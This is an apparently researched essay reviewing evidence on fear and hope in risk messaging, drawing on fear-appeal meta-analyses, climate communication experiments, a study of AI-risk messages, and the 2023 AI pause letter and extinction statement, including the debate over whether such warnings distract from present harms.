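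Officials could point out that other governments spent less. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2010) put American spending on safety research at $254 million for 2005 to 2009, compared with roughly $100 million for the European Union and its members and $65 million for Asia over similar periods. The President's science advisers also warned against setting safety spending at a fixed percentage or increasing it rapidly, because extra money does not immediately produce a proportional increase in good research.

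The safety budget later shrank, again with little public involvement. By 2024 it was less than half its 2013 level, even before adjusting for inflation. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting total nanotechnology research funding by about a third from its 2024 level, and funding for responsible development by about 70%. The request included no nanotechnology funding for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers and had spent $10.5 million in 2024. Some of the decline may reflect questions that researchers had already answered, or changes in how agencies classify their work. But the money was probably also easier to cut because experts and lobbyists had won it without a large public following.

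## Fear and hope in climate and AI messages

Nanotechnology safety research gained funding while the public felt little fear, and *The Day After* frightened viewers without changing the policies they wanted. Campaigners who plan to use fear therefore need to know when frightened people act. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly with health warnings. More recently, researchers have tested urgent messages about climate change, a danger that, like AI risk, no one can remove alone.

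### When fear should lead to action

A fear appeal is a message that describes a harm in order to persuade people to do what it recommends. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. In this model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat worries them, they then judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

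*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes the two reactions the model predicts. People who feel threatened but trust the response turn to "danger control" and deal with the threat, for instance by looking for information or deciding to get vaccinated. If they don't trust the response, they turn to "fear control" and deal with the feeling instead, by avoiding the subject, playing the danger down or rejecting the message.

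Suppose a woman reads that advanced AI could kill everyone and that she should write to her representative to ask for more funding for AI safety research. If she thinks the research could succeed and that politicians notice letters, the model predicts she will write. If she thinks researchers cannot solve the problem in time, it predicts she will decide the warning is exaggerated or stop reading about AI.

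Researchers have predicted from this that a fear appeal without reassurance about the response will backfire, leaving people less persuaded than if they had read nothing. A weaker prediction is only that it will work less well than one with reassurance.

### What decades of fear appeals achieved

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested both predictions in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. They pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. To put attitudes, intentions and behaviour on one scale, they used a measure called Cohen's d:

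d = (average of the fear group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The average effect (d) was 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. The standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the fear appeal was closer to the message's position than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect.

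Fear appeals had an average effect size of 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they didn't. Because the lower figure is still clearly above zero, the results support the weak prediction that efficacy statements make fear appeals more effective, but not the strong prediction that fear appeals work only with them. Tannenbaum and her colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

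Appeals also worked better when they asked for a one-off act, such as a vaccination (an average effect of 0.43), than when they asked for an act that people must repeat, such as exercise (0.21). This is mildly encouraging for campaigners who want a signature or a single donation. Messages that stressed both the severity of a harm and the recipient's own risk had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for messages that stressed severity alone. The effect of severity-only messages on behaviour, as opposed to attitudes and intentions, was not significant.

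Making a frightening message more frightening did not seem to help. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, strong fear appeals did about as well as moderate ones (a difference of −0.05). Tannenbaum and colleagues advise practitioners that fear beyond a moderate level neither helps nor harms. But the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the extra fear could help or harm a fair amount.

The meta-analysis is a weak basis for predictions about AI. In 202 of the 248 samples, the messages were about health, and in about four in five samples, participants answered on the same day they received the message. Results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The comparison of messages with and without efficacy statements is mostly between different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

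Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated the two kinds of efficacy in a later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. They looked only at intentions and behaviour, in 158 comparisons that partly overlap with the earlier set. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended response works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people they could carry out the response made no difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). If this applies to AI, "safety research can solve this problem" should help a campaign more than "writing to your representative takes five minutes". But the claim about research is much harder to support, and campaigners who doubt that the research will succeed in time cannot honestly make it.

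Bigsby and Albarracín also report an average of only 0.06 for environmental and social issues, compared with 0.55 for cancer. The 0.06 figure comes from just 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum's group had found no significant differences between topics. Still, a lower figure would make sense, because a person can protect herself from cervical cancer with a vaccine, while protection from climate change or AI depends on what millions of others do.

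Even for vaccines, there is little evidence about what people do after reading a warning. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, includes only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus did not change how many people got the vaccine.

### Climate messages and four kinds of response

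The results of a climate experiment in 63 countries depended heavily on what the researchers measured. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of 11 exercises or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One exercise aimed to produce negative emotions about climate change. In others, people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation or read that scientists agree about climate change.

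Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, both from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task that involved searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

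| Response | Most effective exercise | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies | Letter to a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | Negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Tree planting | None | No exercise increased it |

The negative emotions exercise produced the biggest gain in the experiment, but on the response that required the least effort. It also appeared to reduce tree planting, perhaps partly because it took longer than most of the other exercises and left participants with less patience for a dull task. When the researchers adjusted for time, five exercises appeared to increase tree planting, but the negative emotions exercise was not one of them.

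The exercise also affected people differently, reducing support for climate policies among participants whose initial belief in climate change ranged from very low to moderate. Campaigners who test a frightening message only on sympathisers would miss this effect. The risk may be greater for AI, where more people have yet to decide whether the danger is real.

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found a more favorable result for fear when they compared 17 exercises among 7,624 American adults. The exercise that most increased people's intentions to act was imagining themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. It also increased fear, anger and perceived risk. Imagining a good future that climate action had brought about did not significantly increase intentions.

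Some of these results fit poorly with Witte's model. The bad-future exercise raised intentions without raising people's belief that climate actions have an impact, while information about the impact of those actions raised that belief but not intentions. A defender of the model could reply that the imagined future was preventable, so participants who already believed that action works had the belief the model requires. Sinclair and colleagues measured only what people intended to do, however, and Vlasceanu's tree-planting task suggests that intentions can be a poor guide to action.

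### Single words, endings and headlines

Some activists have asked journalists to write "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" instead of "climate change". Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested the three phrases on about 2,300 people, using invented tweets attributed to the Associated Press. Participants saw tweets about the effects of climate change, tweets about responses to it, or both. The choice of phrase had no effect on fear, hope, belief in collective action, policy support or intended political action, but "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy.

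This is weak evidence against urgency, because a word or two in a tweet is very little exposure to urgent language. Lauren Feldman also suggested to the magazine Grist that people might no longer notice the terms, since "climate emergency" had become 76 times more common in three years. The subject of the tweets mattered more than their wording. According to the New Statesman (2021), news about the effects of climate change increased fear and lowered people's belief that action could help.

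Another group of researchers changed only the ending of a climate appeal. In two online experiments with 200 and 449 Americans, participants rated the risk at about 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 7 after a gloomy ending and about 5.2 after a hopeful one. The difference was statistically significant in the larger experiment but narrowly missed significance in the smaller one. The researchers then tested 1,115 people from a nationally representative panel and added a fatalistic ending, which suggested it was too late to turn things around. Belief that one's own actions influence climate change was nearly the same after all three endings.

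The researchers nonetheless argued that gloomy endings strengthen this belief, because such endings stirred stronger emotions and people with stronger emotions believed more in their own influence. That argument is weak because the groups did not differ in this belief. People who already felt responsible for the climate may have found the appeal more moving. But the experiment counts against the idea that a single gloomy appeal makes people feel helpless.

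Alyssa Sinclair also worked with journalists to rewrite real climate headlines and opening sentences. In an example from the Center for Media at Risk's *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* (2026), the "crisis" headline was "Climate change threatens to destroy Alaska village", and the "opportunity" headline said the villagers were adapting. Both kinds made people more willing to read and share the stories than the original headlines. *Affective Framing of Environmental News Headlines Influences Engagement, Donations, and Memory* reports that crisis headlines had the strongest effect on sharing and on real donations to charity, but worsened people's memory of the details, while opportunity headlines improved it.

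The donations are among the most useful results here for anyone interested in funding research, because participants gave up real money. But they gave it on the spot, and a campaign that wants people to remember an argument and support a budget for years might do better with the opportunity version.

### An urgent invitation from Extinction Rebellion

For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) ran a field trial with the British branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement. More than 350,000 Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford saw advertisements for a local talk. Some advertisements politely asked people to come, and others urged them not to stand by idly. The researchers paired each text with a picture of flooding, a protest or a diverse group of participants, and counted clicks on the link.

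The urgent text attracted more clicks than the polite one, and urgent text combined with flooding did best. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) adds that people in earlier focus groups had said they preferred polite requests. Campaigners who rely on asking people what would persuade them could therefore end up with less effective wording.

Ganga Shreedhar, who led the study, concluded that "asking nicely backfires", which goes too far. The polite advertisements did worse than the urgent ones, but the trial could not show that they put off anyone who would otherwise have come. The trial also did not include a hopeful version. It mainly tested the call to act, and used the flooding picture to convey severity. Shreedhar acknowledges in LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026) that clicking is not the same as attending, and the researchers could not measure attendance.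 Response was highest in Birmingham and lowest in Cardiff, although Cardiff faces a higher risk of flooding.

### Roniger's experiment on AI

Johanna Roniger compared fear and hope in messages about AI for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI seems to be advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or they escape control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

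Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). They said whether they would support a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and whether they would support a six-month pause on some AI development. They also said how likely they were to read more about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months.

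| Question | Effect of the articles | Feelings and beliefs that went with higher answers |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from AI | Fear article raised it most, then mixed, then hope | Fear, and finding the article credible |
| Federal regulation | All three raised support, with no significant difference between them | Fear, finding the article credible, and believing that regulation would work |
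| Six-month pause | Fear article had the strongest effect | Fear; hope went with lower support |
| Reading and talking about the risks | Fear and hope articles raised intentions slightly | Both fear and hope |

Among readers of the fear article, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers found this article less credible than the others, which limited its effect. The term "climate emergency" similarly reduced credibility in Feldman and Hart's experiment.

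Support for regulation was highest on average after the hope article, but the three articles did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore does not establish that hope creates greater support for regulation, as claimed in an automatic summary posted with Roniger's account. Roniger explains the result by noting that people who felt more fear supported regulation more, but readers of the hope article were more inclined to think that regulation would work and to believe what they had read. The fear article's weaker effect on those two beliefs may have offset the support it gained through fear, as one would expect from Witte's model.

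The pause fits the model less well, because hope was associated with lower support for it. A simple explanation is that people who read that researchers and governments are making progress have less reason to want development to stop. Campaigners for a halt and campaigners for safety research may need different messages, because good news about research could increase support for safety research but reduce support for a halt. This is speculation, however, because none of Roniger's policy questions was about funding for AI safety research.

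Roniger asks readers to interpret the results with some caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to write it. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the statistical analysis. With so many comparisons, some may have reached significance by chance. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out that each emotion had only one article, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not readers' reactions to them, so the links with fear, hope and credibility are correlations.

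The experiment predates 2025, and Americans have since heard far more about AI. Later climate studies, including Sinclair's experiments and the Extinction Rebellion trial, have added evidence from real donations and clicks, but they can only suggest how people would respond to warnings about AI. Researchers have also tested other parts of AI messages, such as forecasts with dates and themes like jobs or children.

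### Fatigue and paralysis

Critics of urgent campaigns say that fear wears people out or leaves them unable to act. The New Statesman, for example, quotes a warning that crisis messages fuel "a state of panic and powerlessness". Paralysis and fatigue are separate effects, because a single message could cause paralysis but fatigue would build up over many. The evidence on them also differs.

Some evidence supports the idea that fear paralyzes people. News about the effects of climate change lowered efficacy beliefs in Feldman and Hart's experiment, and Vlasceanu's negative emotions exercise appeared to reduce tree planting. But Schofield and Pavelchak's study of *The Day After* found that a lower sense of efficacy did not always stop people from intending to act. People also donated more after crisis headlines and clicked more on urgent advertisements, which does not fit the paralysis idea.

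Cheung-Blunden and Zhou's *When Fear Backfires* (2025) appears to demonstrate paralysis directly. They asked 593 Canadians to read either ten ordinary tweets or ten alarming ones about border security and terrorism, say how many they would share, and summarise them. The more fearful participants wanted to share more tweets, but when the tweets were alarming, these participants wrote shorter summaries and finished sooner. Cheung-Blunden and Zhou conclude that communicators should not frighten people too much.

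Their data do not show that fear caused this. The alarming tweets left readers no more fearful than the ordinary ones did, so the fearful participants were probably more anxious to begin with or different in some other way. The effects on the summaries were tiny and barely significant. Writing a short summary of a tweet for a survey company is also a poor measure of whether someone has given up on a cause.

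A milder form of the objection has better support. In *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, a study of Americans' emotions about climate policy, worry was the strongest predictor of support for action, while fear did not predict support once the researchers controlled for other emotions. Steady worry may keep people engaged in a way that fear does not, or people who already want climate policies may describe themselves as worried. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, but it gives campaigners a reason to ask about worry and fear separately.

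Fatigue from repeated warnings remains largely untested, because almost all the experiments described here delivered one message in one sitting. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) notes that long exposure to the words "emergency" and "crisis" might build support for action or cause some audiences to disengage. To find out which happens with AI, researchers would have to send one group of people warnings over several months and compare its letters and donations with those of a group that received none.

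## The 2023 extinction warnings and whether they distract from present harms

The six-month pause in Roniger's survey matched the demand of a real campaign. In spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, two nonprofits published warnings about AI that made headlines around the world. Critics replied that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Some added that such talk benefits the companies that build AI, whose chief executives had joined in the warnings.

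### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. The letter called for a public pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the companies delayed.

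The letter had all three parts of urgency framing. It warned of "loss of control of our civilization", described current systems as already becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and demanded immediate action. But extinction was only part of its subject. Of its four questions to readers, the first was about propaganda, the second about automating jobs, and the last two about nonhuman minds and losing control. Its footnotes cited a paper on the dangers of language models co-written by Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of extinction warnings.

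The letter's proposals also included public funding for technical AI safety research, along with new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, audits and liability for harm. People who supported the letter may have had no view on the research funding.

On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later reached 31,810. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff say they wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They admit that people maliciously added some false names after the letter leaked early, and that not every signatory agreed with all of it.

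The companies kept training AI models. Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them and that they were in a "race to the bottom".

### Twenty-two words about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that the centre kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the details. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message".

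More than 350 people signed the statement, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of these three companies had not signed the pause letter. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leaders from Meta signed.

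The statement emphasised severity but omitted the other two parts of urgency framing, a timeline and a specific call to action. A chief executive could therefore sign it without changing anything at work. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the centre wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.

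### What governments did afterwards

Officials noticed the warnings. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the extinction statement and wrote that his government was looking at it carefully. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the institute's letter with starting "the global conversation about AI risk" and listed developments since then, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. President Biden issued an executive order on AI at the end of October. In November, Britain held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and it later put public money into AI safety research.

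None of this shows that the warnings caused the response. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had given governments separate reasons to look at AI, and the European Union already had a draft law to strengthen. Before the extinction statement appeared, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met Biden to discuss regulation, and Altman had asked a Senate committee for it. A year later, the institute's director, Aguirre (2024), made the more modest claim in *The Pause Letter* that the letter "represented" a concern that was already widespread and growing.

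The warnings seem more likely to have influenced what officials discussed than whether they acted. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how existential risk from AI reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the summit. A one-sentence warning signed by the heads of three leading companies probably made it easier for a politician to mention extinction without looking foolish. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter, complained in September 2023 that there had been plenty of talk and no new laws.

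### Who disagreed, and why

In April 2023, between the two statements, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults. An estimated 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support. Rethink Priorities suggested that its figure was lower because its wording was more neutral and mentioned technology leaders who disagreed with the letter.

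In the same poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, but 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's effects. When the pollsters asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Many people therefore supported strict measures against a danger they seldom thought about.

In another 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed a new sample of 1,101 people about the same statement and sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. One answer could contain several reasons.

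| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |

About 31% of this sample disagreed, and roughly one in nine of all respondents disagreed because they put other priorities first. The wording probably encouraged this objection. Many said that AI was not as serious as nuclear war or a pandemic, which is a reason to reject the comparison but not necessarily to oppose work on AI risk. Others named climate change. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people.

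The people who answered "not yet" objected to the claim that the danger is near, which the sentence does not make. Many seemed to think that nobody needed to worry about extinction now if today's AI could not cause it. Rethink Priorities suggests that campaigners could answer them by explaining that preparation takes a long time, without predicting that powerful AI will come soon. This advice is untested. The study's sample was also small and unweighted, and people's stated reasons may be justifications they thought of afterwards.

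### The distraction argument

Most of the problems these respondents wanted to put first were unrelated to AI. The best-known critics of the warnings instead complained that extinction talk draws attention away from AI's present harms. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from before 2023, had already reported experts' concern that stories of superintelligence may distract from pressing current issues.

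*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects the main versions, from 2023 and 2024, of the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Gebru called the extinction narrative a diversion. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and lost privacy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that focusing entirely on existential threats takes attention away from "things that are really important right now". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserve full attention. *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, was concerned that the warnings would divert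 money and legislators' time as well as public attention.

Swoboda and colleagues turn these complaints into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on AI policy.
- It helps companies steer discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

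The second premise is that if these effects occur, they distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. They think ChatGPT explains the surge of investment better than warnings do. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They argue that attention is not always zero-sum, because a law against present harms may also reduce future ones. But they concede that some distraction is possible, because the best measures against biased data may do little to prevent extinction.

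Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute. The Californian example also supports the paper's case less than it seems to, because the veto shows that the governor was not distracted, but legislators had already spent time on the bill. The argument depends on how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings, and examples of laws cannot show that.

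### An experiment on 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a narrower version of the argument, that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, who are political scientists, ran three online experiments with samples balanced for gender and ideology. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording their predictions in advance so that they could not choose them afterwards to suit the results.

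In each study, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing style consistent across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants in Study 1 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in Study 2 rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be if they occurred, and those in Study 3 rated all three. The table compares the group that read about extinction with the control group.

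| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
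| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they tested many hypotheses.

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, and the rise in Study 1 was significant, whereas distraction should have lowered them. Reading about one danger may make AI in general seem more dangerous, much as Kahan and Rejeski suspected that fear of weapons had spread to nanotechnology. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had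 read.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just missed significance. The paper's title is therefore more confident than the data allow. Study 3 did not find a similar fall, and its published figures imply a rough 95% interval of −0.18 to +0.40, so a drop that large is unlikely among its participants. The two studies' results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Study 2 included Britons, and its participants rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated every statement. In the body of the paper, Hoes and Gilardi claim only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading.

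Even a cleaner result would not have answered Buolamwini. Participants can rate bias and extinction as equally serious without giving anything up, but newspapers have limited space, legislatures limited time and research funders limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Participants' exposure to the headlines was also small compared with the coverage of 2023. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

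### Laws, searches and grants

Evidence about institutions is weaker but closer to what the critics fear. Biden's executive order covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement, as Swoboda and colleagues note. It would probably have neglected these present harms if extinction had crowded out everything else. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference.

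The British summit fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that national governments and other international bodies were already dealing with present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee, by contrast, called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The article adds that neither side of the debate pays enough attention to harms in poorer countries, such as the misinformation Kenya had already experienced.

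On public interest, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis of Google searches. Searches for AI ethics researchers and organisations stayed about level or rose during and after that spring's coverage. In a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3. The model assumes that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search, which is hard to believe. The analyst works in AI governance and leans towards the extinction-risk side.

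Funding for work on AI's present harms continued after the extinction warnings. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year, $570,000 grant in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on current harms.

These figures don't measure how much attention present harms would have received in 2023 without the extinction warnings. Interest in AI grew so much that year that attention to bias could have risen while shrinking as a share of the total. The evidence makes it very unlikely that interest in present harms collapsed, but the warnings may have displaced some of it.

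Three years later, experts were still concerned about a range of AI risks, not only extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%).

### Whether the warnings served the companies

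The other main criticism is about motives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), its columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman, because it implied that the product was powerful enough to end the world.

The writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a political motive. He noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign was linked to executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had asked for regulation and then gained a say in writing it. Altman had said he supported government licences for the makers of the largest models, which smaller rivals might find harder to obtain. Gebru questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI and then warn about it.

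The signatories and their defenders had several answers. Hendrycks said that many people in AI had worried privately for some time. Many signatories were academics with no AI company to protect. Altman told senators that the technology could "go quite wrong" and that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent it. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. Answering the charge that the pause letter fuelled hype, the Future of Life Institute said that the leading laboratories were openly trying to build human-level AI, but accepted that it might be wrong about how soon they would succeed.

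The signers' motives are hard to observe, but what they committed to is easier to see. The heads of the leading companies signed a one-sentence warning that required nothing of them, while few people at those companies signed the letter that would have interrupted their work. This is consistent with the warning being marketing, but also with executives being sincerely afraid and unwilling to stop while their competitors continue, which is how Tegmark explained their behaviour.

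Other people in the debate had interests too. Soon after signing the pause letter, Musk was reportedly backing a rival to ChatGPT, and a pause would have given that rival time to catch up. Clegg's employer, Meta, was developing large models and had reason to prefer that governments not regulate future systems. These interests are not evidence of whether the danger is real.

For a campaign, it matters more whether the public discounts a warning because of who signed it. Rethink Priorities did not report suspicion of the companies among people's reasons for disagreeing with the extinction statement. In 2023, at least, people who rejected the warning mostly objected to its content.

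## Telling people that transformative AI will arrive soon

Some of the Americans who rejected the extinction statement said that AI was not a threat yet. A campaign could answer them with a timeline, but that helps only if people believe it and if believing it makes them want more done. Two political scientists have tested this with forecasts of job loss. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, gives dates for much worse outcomes.

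### Why a nearer date should matter

Construal level theory in psychology holds that people think about near things concretely and distant things abstractly. *Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) applies the theory to climate change, where seeing the problem as abstract and distant may weaken people's will to act. Someone who imagines AI causing job losses in 2060 might think "the economy will change", but if she imagines them two years from now, she might think of her own desk and rent. The second thought should worry her more and make her want the government to do more.

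The theory also covers kinds of distance other than time. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, lists four: distance in time, in space, between oneself and other people, and between what is real or probable and what is imagined or improbable. To most people, an AI takeover probably seems distant mainly in the last sense, and giving a date does little to change that.

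According to the same study, there is little evidence that making climate change feel closer leads to action by itself. Much of the supporting evidence is correlational, so it may only show that people who already care about the climate feel closer to it. In Vlasceanu's experiment, the exercise that made climate change feel closer had the largest effect on belief, but not on policy support.

### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

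For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that, according to experts, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The three versions differed only in the arrival date given for this "transformative AI", which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group, the control, read no timeline.

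Participants then estimated when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were about job loss. They also rated several policies. One was more funding for AI research, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a release from Menon's university, UC Merced.

| Outcome | Effect of reading a date |
|---|---|
| Expected date of automation | Somewhat sooner at most |
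| Worry about job loss | Higher for the three dates combined; taken singly, significant only for 2060 |
| Universal basic income | No general increase from nearer dates |
| Limits on automation | No general increase from nearer dates |
| Funding for job retraining | No general increase from nearer dates |
| Funding for AI research | No separate figure in the abstract or release; policy preferences as a whole did not change |

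Accounts of the worry result disagree. The university's release opens by saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later attributes the only significant rise to the 2060 text. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one. Menon and Zhang's more restrained abstract reports that the three texts together increased concern, but that nearer dates did not generally do so.

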